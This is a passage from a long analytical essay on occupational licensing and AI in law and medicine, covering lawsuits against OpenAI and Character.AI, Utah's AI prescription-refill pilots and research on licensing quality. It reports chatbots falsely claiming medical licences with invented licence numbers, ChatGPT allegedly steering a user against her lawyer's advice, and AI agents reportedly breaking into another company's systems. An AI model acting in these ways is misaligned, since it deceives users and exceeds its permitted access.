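In November 2021, Nippon Life stopped paying Graciela Dela Torre benefits under her employer's disability insurance. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all claims in return for a payment, and the court dismissed the case permanently. A year later, according to Nippon Life, ChatGPT's answers encouraged her to distrust her lawyer's advice that the case was closed, and she fired her lawyers.

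A federal rule lets courts reopen finished cases for reasons such as fraud or new evidence. ChatGPT allegedly proposed two grounds under it, that her lawyers had pressured her to sign a blank signature page and that she had seen some of the terms only afterwards. It then drafted the motion. The judge denied it within about three weeks, writing that her "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen the lawsuit. By then she had sued other companies in a second case, and in March 2025 she added Nippon Life as a defendant. The insurer counts about 30 filings in the old case after the motion and nearly 60 in the new one, and puts its costs at about $300,000.

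Nippon Life claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practised law without a licence. It wants its $300,000 back, $10 million in punitive damages, a declaration that OpenAI broke Illinois law, and an order barring it from practising law in the state.

The choice of statute may matter a good deal, and Kalish explains that Illinois has two. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, says that no "person" may practise law without a licence. It was first aimed at unlicensed people who represented others in court, and in 1841 the state's supreme court used it to reject a brief that an unlicensed agent had signed for a litigant. A 1917 law, passed after companies had begun to compete with lawyers for business outside the courtroom, bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 law the obvious fit for OpenAI, but Nippon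 Life pleaded only the Attorney Act.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued its chatbot cannot practise law because it isn't a person and has no legal skill to apply. OpenAI says Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to assess the quality of her arguments. Mealey's' *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company answers the interference claim by arguing that a program that predicts likely outputs cannot have the knowledge the claim requires.

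According to Kalish, Nippon Life replies that it sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT. The insurer argues that a manufacturer is responsible for its product, that OpenAI formed the necessary intent through the way it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. The complaint adds that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged and so had a commercial reason to encourage Dela Torre. Nippon Life has also pointed the judge to OpenAI's own report on an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI described the agents there as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which is hard to reconcile with its description of ChatGPT in court. OpenAI answers that the legal question is whether the AI desired the outcome, and that persistence does not show desire.

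The argument that ChatGPT is only a tool seems strongest against the first two claims, which depend on what somebody knew or intended. It is weaker against the licensing claim. A vending machine that dispensed prescription drugs would not be a person either, but its owner could not use that as a defense. The company's argument from self-representation is better, since people have always been free to argue their own cases with the help of a book. But the exemption covers the litigant, not whoever helps. Kalish thinks the case would be clear-cut if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same advice.

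The outcome may depend on whether ChatGPT is more like the friend or the book. It allegedly picked the legal grounds for one person's case and wrote them up, which a scrivener may not do. Illinois courts also define the practice of law to include all advice to clients on legal matters. But under that definition, almost any useful answer to a legal question would count as practicing law, and a judge may hesitate to outlaw something so many people in Illinois do every week.

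OpenAI's terms of use do not clearly support either side. In October 2025 the company prohibited users from relying on ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Nippon Life argues that the lack of such a rule before then made OpenAI complicit. OpenAI could describe the change as a sensible precaution, but a rule for users does not stop the model from answering.

Unauthorized-practice rules exist to protect clients, but the plaintiff here is the opponent of Dela Torre, the person closest to being a client. Dela Torre herself told a court that ChatGPT was designed for people like her. Courts can address the burden on an opponent more directly, for example by fining a litigant or requiring permission for further filings. The first judge quickly disposed of the motion to reopen without ruling on ChatGPT. The lawsuit was still pending in October 2026.

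### A psychiatrist called Emilie

The closest medical counterpart is Pennsylvania's lawsuit, filed on May 1, 2026, against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create and talk to AI characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile reads "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When the investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired, Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment, and said that as a doctor she could judge whether medication might help. Asked about a licence, Emilie claimed to hold one in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

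The state relies on its ordinary Medical Practice Act, which predates such chatbots. Under the Act, a court may stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anybody, so the state avoids the hardest part of Nippon Life's task. The Shapiro Administration, which announced the suit, is seeking a preliminary injunction.

A company spokesperson replied that the characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, according to Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026). The law firm doubts that this will be enough when a character gives a specific licence number. Users, who have made more than 18 million characters, can also invent their own doctors, which is a harder problem. TechTarget reports a prediction that the company will invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. That defence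 would cover the profile better than the conversation, because the company's model, not a user, generated the licence number.

The lawsuit does not seem to have deterred the rest of the industry, at least at first. A month later, White (2026) reported in *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* on a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA. A reporter sought a diagnosis from characters on popular companion and role-playing sites, and on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) the chatbots gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Replika's character at first declined to give advice and recommended seeing a health-care provider, but it gave a number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to hold licences.

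A month is too short to judge deterrence, but the test shows how narrow the state's target is. Character.AI could satisfy a court by preventing its characters from claiming licences, and users who feel sad and empty could still have much the same conversation about depression. A general-purpose chatbot that discusses the same symptoms without calling itself a doctor falls outside the main allegation.

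One private lawsuit targets the advice itself. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive. If that is what happened, the harm is much worse than an insurer's legal bill, and a disclaimer about licences would not have prevented it. The parents could also sue for negligence without mentioning a licence, so the licensing claim would matter most if it meant they did not have to prove that the advice was careless.

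### What the threat deters

Enforcement deters small providers far more than large ones, because defending a case costs about the same regardless of the defendant's size. Suppose it costs $1 million. That is 50 cents per customer for a company with LegalZoom's 2 million customers, but $500 per debtor for a nonprofit that hopes to help 2,000 debtors, who cannot pay it. A large company can also sue the regulator, as LegalZoom did, or ask the legislature for an exemption.

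The products that enforcement prevents therefore tend to be little known. Curl and colleagues worry about debt-defence tools that nobody has dared to offer, and the courtroom earpiece never got past an announcement. Such cases are hard to count because the survey of officials and the published rulings both miss developers who take legal advice, hear that the legal position is unclear and build something else. A record of the products that survived will so make enforcement look weaker than it is.

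Courts sometimes shut down a working service. In 2021 the Florida Supreme Court permanently barred TIKD, a company that contested traffic tickets for a fixed price. Customers uploaded a photo of the ticket, and TIKD hired a licensed Florida lawyer to contest it and paid the fine if the lawyer lost. Although licensed lawyers did all the legal work, the court objected to a company without a licence selling legal services. As with Opternative's eye tests, having a licensed professional at the end of the process did not protect the company.

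When a product survives, enforcement usually changes how the provider describes it and the terms of sale. Texas required a disclaimer, the FTC restricted DoNotPay's advertising, and Pennsylvania mainly objects to a false credential. In Friedman's terms, this moves licensing somewhat closer to certification. North Carolina is the main exception, because its settlement required a lawyer to work on the contents of the forms.

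A win for Nippon Life could break this pattern. If the court barred OpenAI from practising law in Illinois, and the order covered advice as broadly as the state's courts define it, OpenAI would have to make ChatGPT refuse most legal questions from people there. Lawyers elsewhere could copy the suit, and other AI companies might add refusals without waiting to be sued. But the order would bind only OpenAI. People in Illinois could still use another company's chatbot or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run at home. With an open-weight model run at home, the bar would have only the users to sue, and the law allows people to do their own legal work.

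Enforcement also loses political support when ordinary people like the product. Texas legislators overruled a federal court within months to keep legal-form software such as Quicken Family Lawyer on sale, and far more people now use chatbots than ever used that program. Medicine may be different. Legislators in the seven states that Ruder lists acted on therapy chatbots without waiting for a licensing board to test an old statute, and they had no large group of satisfied customers to placate.

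How a dispute is settled matters more to the software's users than who won. The Texas disclaimer warns users not to rely on the document, though they bought it because they had no one else to turn to, and it doesn't require anyone to read the document. North Carolina's terms at least required a named lawyer to read the clauses and left the company liable for the result.

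## Whether governments will keep work reserved for licence holders

The authorities who confronted LegalZoom and Character.AI had to apply rules written before the software existed. Since 2025, several governments have started to rewrite their rules, in opposite directions. Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions, while Illinois forbids AI to provide therapy. When a licensing board opposes such a change, the result depends largely on how much power the state has given the board.

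### A board's power over its competitors

North Carolina gave a lot of power to its dental board, where six of the eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters aimed at stopping non-dentists from offering teeth whitening, although state law did not mention whitening. Most of the dentists who had complained to the board objected to the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The letters drove the cheaper providers out of the market.

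States may limit competition, but in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a board controlled by active practitioners may do so only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises the board. The supervising official must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market. Having that power without using it is not enough. These conditions closely resemble the tests of detection, rejection and independence for a licensed reviewer of AI output, except that the official reviews a board's decisions.

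Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board was simply a state agency, and that courts would struggle to decide how many practitioners it takes to control a board. Some states responded to the ruling by increasing their control over boards. Georgia, for example, gave its governor power to approve or veto board rules.

The ruling helps a software company that gets a threatening letter from a board acting alone, as LegalZoom did. An AI company can use antitrust law against a board that stretches an old statute, but not against legislators who pass a new one, because a legislature is the state itself. The Supreme Court has treated state supreme courts the same way when they write the rules for lawyers, as most do.

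### Utah's waiver

Utah's medical board could not have sent such letters against the state's wishes. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it run a regulatory sandbox, in which the government waives specified rules for an approved product, for a limited time and under conditions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office needs the signature of the agency that enforces a rule before waiving it. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which, like the office, is part of the Department of Commerce. The medical board only advises the division.

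Doctronic, the first company to get a waiver for prescribing, runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite being titled a draft. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the agreement on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which described Doctronic as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

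A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks whether the drug is working and about any side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor, which it must also do whenever the patient or pharmacist requests it. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

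The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances or injections. Doctors were to check the AI's decisions less and less as the pilot went on:

- **Phase one:** a licensed physician reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it.
- **Phase two:** the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
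- **Phase three:** physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

In return, the division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promised not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The agreement is hard to reconcile with the state's FAQ, which presents the named physician as accountable for each refill and says that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". A doctor who reviews every request does more than act as the named prescriber, so the promise on discipline probably matters most from phase two onwards, when renewals go out before any doctor has seen them.

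Utah therefore gave up much of its threat to a doctor's licence at the stage where the doctor is least involved. Patients can still sue, but in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said that courts had not settled whether the company behind the AI would be as responsible as a doctor who signs. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI.

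### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by eight physicians and three physician assistants, the board said it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

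The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office noted that 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter and that the board's role is advisory. They added that agreeing on the letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the purpose of Utah's open-meetings law. They mainly argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician still reviewed every renewal.

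That was a good reason not to stop phase one in April, but it did not answer the board's objection to refills without a physician's judgment, which the later phases would allow. The state said practising medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. It did not say it had consulted the board.

The board had no vote but gained some influence over the details. It set up an AI working group that now meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards about particular drugs. It proposed dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding questions about bleeding before every refill of a blood thinner and a physician visit after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide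 and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list.

The office also proposed changes to Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. The pilot had been live for four months by then, and a patient harmed in that time would have had to contest the original terms. The FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice cover or insure themselves.

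Much of the memorandum concerns information the AI lacks. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full medical record may show failing kidneys or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, either of which could make a refill dangerous. The office concedes that this gap matters most for chronic disease, the use Doctronic was testing. It argues that ordinary practice often falls short too. Covering doctors approve queues of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission.

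The office rejected a strict requirement for records, partly because an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and note the reason when they decline. It reasoned that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet under the same memorandum, patients need current test results to get blood thinners and a blood test to get chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure pill. The board seems to have been right on that point, at least for those drugs.

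Professional associations also tried to exert influence through the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

### What the first five months showed

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases in the results Utah published in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and the first reviewer agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first reviewer wanted more information, a second looked at the case. One or the other approved 97 percent of the recommendations.

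The AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The first physician approved about 66 of these and the second approved about four more, leaving about two that neither approved.

The 97 percent figure somewhat overstates the AI's performance. A second physician saw a case only if the first had held it back, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Some renewals that the first physician approved might have worried another. Still, the second physician shared the first one's doubts in about a third of the disputed cases, far more often than if reviewers were objecting at random, so the doubts in those cases were probably about something real.

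The AI passed the other 28 requests to a physician. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* lists the need for new laboratory work as one reason. Reviewers agreed with 69 percent of these referrals and thought the other 31 percent, about nine of the original 100 requests, were too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the 91 percent figure will no longer describe the system in use, because the newly approved cases will be less clear-cut.

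An office presentation to the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible comparison, since doctors differ about refills. But the reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, two careful doctors could both approve the renewal and be wrong. Agreement therefore shows that the AI reasons from its notes much as these physicians do, but it is weaker evidence that the notes are complete.

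The reviewers also worked for the company, which needed good results to reach the next phase. Cigna's doctors were in a similar position when they signed denials in batches, but Doctronic's physicians questioned nearly one recommendation in ten, so they were not approving everything. The state has started an independent evaluation of the company's data. The state reported no serious safety incidents in the first three months, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says an outside team found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit.

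A pilot this small would probably produce few serious incidents. If 250 renewals go through without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 80. Utah later improved the test by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, instead of 250 of any kind, before the pilot could advance. Easy statin refills therefore no longer count towards the total for blood thinners.

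### From every case to a sample

News coverage sometimes overstated the pilot's progress. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described Utah as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, but a doctor was still approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. The 12-month agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the office extended it.

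Accounts of how review will be cut back also differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check 10 percent of cases in phase two and a random sample in phase three. Under the signed agreement, they check every phase-two case after the fact, and the state's April letter also says that review will take place soon after each prescription. If the company's plan is now 10 percent, the change is large, because phase two is the first time patients receive drugs that no physician has approved in advance.

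Sampling would find common faults, but slowly. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in one out of 200, or five a month. Physicians who reviewed a 10 percent sample, or 100 renewals, and caught every error in it would have about a 39 percent chance of finding one in a given month. With a 5 percent sample, the chance would be 22 percent. Over a year, the 10 percent sample would almost certainly turn up at least one error, but by then about 60 patients would have had a serious error in their renewals. Reviewing the riskiest drugs more heavily would work better than sampling everything at the same rate.

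Utah's newer pilots follow the same pattern with different thresholds. Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires it to reach a set rate of agreement with physicians at each stage. Nolla Health goes further than either because its AI may issue a first prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year programme in which adults with mild or moderate acne get creams and gels through an app.

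| Company and task | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewing about 190 drugs | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health, renewing psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
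| Nolla Health, first acne prescriptions | 100 patients | Next 500 patients, daily, then a weekly sample | At least 95% |

Doctronic's 91 percent and 97 percent would both fail Legion's test. The comparison is a little unfair, since a psychiatric list may be narrower and the companies may count disagreements differently. But the Doctronic agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark and sets no passing mark, so the state has more room to decide afterwards what is good enough.

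Nolla's AI can choose only from treatments that its designers approved in advance, so even its worst mistakes should be fairly mild. Utah has also approved August AI for refills and Expect Fitness for designing women's pelvic floor exercises, which is physical therapists' work. Neither had started by early October 2026. The office has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals, and has raised the idea of eventually licensing AI itself.

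A state can waive only its own laws. Federal law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to prescribe it, and software may also count as a medical device that needs approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises both questions. They may not matter much for now. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. A later administration could decide otherwise, and the physician's name on each prescription is there partly to protect against that.

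### New York's bill and the therapy laws

New York's senators have considered the opposite approach for most licensed professions, including medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering and law. Bill S7263 would forbid chatbot owners to let their chatbots give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if a person without a licence gave it. Anyone harmed could sue for their losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence.

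The bill is probably narrower than the word "information" suggests. Its ban applies only where a person would be committing a crime by giving the same answer, and an unlicensed person may explain to anyone what a beta blocker does. The bill would keep the old line between information and advice, but leave judges in damages suits to decide where it falls. A cautious company would probably not wait for those rulings before making its chatbot refuse anything close to the line, and people who cannot afford a professional would lose the most useful answers first.

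Still, S7263 would fix two weaknesses in current enforcement. It would make disclaimers a weaker defence than Character Technologies hopes they are in Pennsylvania. It would also let people who were harmed sue, whereas in the Illinois case against OpenAI the plaintiff is the user's opponent. In June 2026 the bill went back to the Senate's Rules Committee. If it does not pass by the end of the year, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

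The laws that states have passed are much narrower. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law allowing only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for notes and scheduling, but it may not conduct therapy with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so it may well not cover a chatbot that presents itself as a supportive friend.

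Nevada's law, also from 2025, bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can deliver professional mental health care, and restricts how licensed therapists use AI with patients. Tennessee's 2026 law is narrower still. It forbids companies to advertise or present AI as a qualified mental health professional, so it protects only a title, as certification does. Only Illinois clearly reserves the work itself, and its law relies on therapists to approve AI-drafted plans but does not specify how long their review should take.

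### England, Japan and Texas

England reserves less legal work than American states do. Anybody may give legal advice there, and non-lawyers may own law firms, but only authorised people may conduct litigation. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court and charges £2 for a first reminder letter.

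Garfield obtained a licence as a firm, so the regulator did not need to waive the requirement. Its AI must get the client's approval before each step and may not suggest case law, where invented citations are a known risk. Solicitors at the firm remain responsible for everything it produces. Philip Young, a solicitor and one of its founders, planned to check every document at first and move to sampling later, much as in Utah. Young has good reason to protect the firm's reputation, but he also decides when to check less and, as a part owner, benefits from the savings.

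Japan's restrictions on paid legal work by non-lawyers were so broad that makers of contract-review software worried about breaking the law. In 2023 the Ministry of Justice explained which of these services were acceptable, and in October 2026 the government went further with a plan to ease the rules on AI in licensed work. A national plan matters more in Japan than it would in the United States, where each state would have to act separately, but companies cannot rely on it until it becomes law or official guidance.

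Texas restricts legal work by people without a law licence more tightly than legal work by software. In August 2024 the state's supreme court gave preliminary approval to rules that would have let licensed paraprofessionals, who have less training than lawyers, handle some family, probate and debt matters for people on low incomes. Lawyers objected, and the court shelved the plan before its planned start that December. Because Texas exempts legal software from its licensing rules, a Texan can buy a program that drafts a will but cannot hire an experienced paralegal to draft one without a lawyer's supervision, even though the paralegal could ask questions, notice confusion and answer to a regulator.

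### Which work is opening up

Governments have loosened the rules mainly for narrow, repetitive tasks where they can list the permitted outcomes in advance. A prescription refill continues a treatment that a doctor chose, an acne gel is chosen from a short list, and a small debt claim follows a standard sequence of letters and forms. Mistakes in these tasks are usually easy to correct, although a wrong refill of a blood thinner is an exception. Many professionals will also not much miss this work, since doctors often complain about refill requests and few solicitors can make money pursuing a £500 debt.

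Therapy is the clearest case of states reserving a task for licence holders. It has no short list of permitted answers, and the people who seek it may be in danger. Utah also keeps controlled drugs, emergencies and unstable patients out of its pilots. None of the American changes lets AI perform surgery, approve a building design or appear in court. In law, American reform has mostly been about who else may do the work. The legal profession has been more successful at keeping its work reserved, partly because judges write the rules and lawyers comment on them.

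The loosening is also easier to reverse. Utah's office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Its FAQ allows a company 12 months and at most two 12-month extensions, though the signed Doctronic agreement mentions only one. The licensing rule applies again as soon as the waiver ends. The therapy laws stay in force until a legislature repeals them, and Carollo and colleagues found that legislatures seldom repeal licensing requirements.

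Utah's legislators will have to vote for the change if it is to last. The agreement with Doctronic requires monthly figures on how often the AI agrees with physicians, on complaints and on any harm the company learns of. It does not require a comparison with similar patients whose own doctors renewed their prescriptions. Without one, legislators will find it hard to tell how safe the AI's refills are compared with doctors' refills.

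## Whether a licence predicts better work

Utah relies on licensed physicians to judge whether an AI's prescription refills are sound, and North Carolina relies on licensed engineers to vouch for AI drawings. Requiring a licence protects the public better than using trained reviewers without one only if licence holders know more, or take more care because they could lose the licence.

A licence could improve work by making people train, by keeping weaker candidates out, or by letting a board remove people who do bad work. Economists have studied training and entry far more than removal, mostly in occupations that only some states license. In a review of this research, *Occupational Licensing in the United States* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), the economist Janna Johnson reports a broad consensus that licences raise pay, but warns strongly against applying a result from one occupation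 to another. Boards also keep poor records of how their requirements have changed, so researchers often cannot tell what a licence required in a given year.

Some licensing requirements probably measure very little. Until 2021, American medical students had to pass an exam in clinical and communication skills, which they could take in only five cities. It cost $2,000 plus travel, and more than 90 percent passed. Medical educators generally thought it assessed those skills badly. Johnson doubts that dropping it made new doctors worse.

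### What buyers are willing to pay

The quality of most services is hard to measure directly, so Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, infer it from what buyers do. They study occupations that only some states license, such as dental assisting, which Minnesota licenses and Wisconsin does not. Using a federal survey, they calculate the share of workers in each occupation and state who report holding a government licence. They then test whether pay and employment are unusual where that share is unusually high, after allowing for what is typical of the occupation and of the state. The method works if it is largely arbitrary which states license an occupation.

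Fully licensing an entirely unlicensed occupation raises wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and cuts employment by 29 percent. Total hours therefore fall by about 27 percent, and spending on the service by about 16 percent.

To infer quality from these figures, Kleiner and Soltas use other researchers' estimates of how much buyers cut back when a price rises. If buyers cut back less than those estimates predict, they must value the service more than before. By this reckoning, the extra value offsets 80 percent of the price increase. If a job that cost $100 now costs $115, buyers think it is worth about $12 more and are about $3 worse off. Workers lose more, because higher wages make up for only 60 percent of what the required training costs them. Overall, licensing reduces the value that workers and buyers gain from trading the service by about 12 percent.

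A $12 gain in value on a $100 job would be fairly good evidence that licences improve work if buyers could judge its quality. But Johnson points out that buyers will also pay more if they merely believe a licence improves quality. A licence that only reassured buyers would look the same in these data as one that improved the work. Kleiner and Soltas accept that their method assumes buyers make no such mistakes. It also assumes that bad work harms only the buyer, so it leaves out harm to others, such as a passer-by hit by a falling beam.

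The inference depends heavily on the employment figure, and researchers disagree about it. Johnson reports that Nicholas Carollo compared states that first licensed an occupation at different dates and found that, after 25 years, wages were only 4 percent higher and employment had risen modestly. If more people bought the service at a higher price, their opinion of it must have risen by more than Kleiner and Soltas estimate.

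These results don't directly cover doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas find that buyers value a licence more in occupations that more states license. Extending that trend to occupations that every state licenses, they estimate that a licence raises what buyers will pay by 50 percent, enough to make licensing worthwhile. This is the paper's most encouraging estimate for anyone who wants a doctor to approve an AI's prescriptions, but it extrapolates beyond the data.

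### From midwives to Uber drivers

The clearest gain from licensing comes from midwifery, which American states and cities began regulating at different times between 1900 and 1940. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) use those differences in timing to estimate the effect. Requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 percent, and may have modestly reduced deaths among infants. About 600 American mothers died for every 100,000 births in that period, so licensing would mean 42 to 48 fewer deaths per 100,000.

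Midwifery was a good candidate for improvement through licensing because many midwives had little formal training and a mistake could kill. More recent research mostly concerns people who are already fairly competent, or work in which mistakes do little harm. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 studies of licensing and quality. Twelve found no effect, nine had mixed results, five linked licensing to better work and three linked it to worse work. The institute campaigns against licensing and classified the results itself, so its tally may be biased toward its position, although it does include the midwifery research.

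Three of the five favourable results concern real estate agents and brokers and are based on consumer complaints or disciplinary actions. Other studies on the list use Yelp ratings, flight delays or judges' scores for flower arrangements. Counting the results gives a study of florists the same weight as a study of maternal deaths.

The list includes three studies of accountants, and none found an effect. One, by the economist John Barrios, examined the rule requiring 150 hours of college credit, roughly a fifth year of study, to become a certified public accountant. The rule made no difference to how quickly accountants won promotion or how long they stayed at a firm. Promotion is a reasonable measure of the quality of their work because employers see that work every day. But the study compares accountants with more schooling to those with somewhat less, so it does not show that an untrained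 person could do the job.

Teachers are the most studied occupation on the list. Of eight studies, five found mixed results, one found that licensing helped, one that it hurt, and one that it made no difference. The study that found a benefit and the one that found no difference both covered New York schools, appeared in 2008 and shared an author, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the details. In the study that found no difference, Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger found that a teacher's certification status had at most a small effect on pupils' test scores, but that teachers with the same status differed widely and persistently in effectiveness. A head teacher would therefore learn much more about a teacher from a year of observation than from the certificate.

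Uber offers an unusually clean comparison because the app generally sends the nearest driver, so riders do not choose whether theirs is licensed. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compared trips by licensed and unlicensed drivers around New York City and New Jersey, and trips before and after Houston loosened its rules. Neither riders' ratings nor electronic measurements of driving gave consistent evidence that licensing helped. In Houston, the newcomers did as well as the drivers who had held licences, despite marked differences in age and experience. Presumably almost all of them could already drive, which limits what an extra licence could add.

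*The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026) is broader, covering 38 occupations and 15 million American businesses. Licensing requirements were not generally associated with higher consumer ratings, and were sometimes associated with lower ones. Ratings probably capture punctuality and manners quite well, but a customer rating an electrician can't see the wiring behind the wall.

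These studies suggest that a licence helps most when it teaches basic skills to people who lacked them and when bad work does serious harm. They give much less support to adding requirements for people who are already trained. Bad work in medicine and engineering can do serious harm, and a newly qualified doctor knows more medicine than a random member of the public. But in AI oversight, the choice is often between a licensed professional and someone with less training who has experience of the task.

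### Lawyers and trained nonlawyers

The best evidence on that choice in law comes from Engstrom and Knowlton of Stanford, who argue for letting trained nonlawyers do more. They gathered nearly a century of research on people who lawfully do legal work without a law degree, such as advocates who help veterans claim benefits, and ranked the studies by rigour.

The least rigorous evidence is mostly agencies' opinions and court findings. In 1963, for example, the US Patent Office told the Supreme Court that it saw no significant difference between lawyers and nonlawyers in skill or ethics. When Virginia's bar tried to keep nonlawyers from handling house sales in the 1990s, it named 31 cases of alleged harm, out of tens of thousands of such sales over 15 years. Faulty deeds can take decades to come to light, so the short list is weak evidence that nonlawyers did good work.

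States that license legal paraprofessionals have also surveyed the people who deal with them. In Arizona, 88 percent of the judges who responded agreed that paraprofessionals knew the court rules, but only 55 percent of lawyers did. Lawyers may be harsher because they compete with paraprofessionals, but about two thirds of each group said hearings took longer with a paraprofessional than with a lawyer. All 34 clients who answered were satisfied. These surveys are small, and most of the judges did not reply.

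Twelve studies compare lawyers with nonlawyers more directly. Records from two federal programmes show how often people won their cases:

| Tribunal and period | No representative (%) | Nonlawyer (%) | Lawyer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security hearings, 1983 | 43.7 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
| Board of Veterans' Appeals, figures cited in 1985 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 18.3 |
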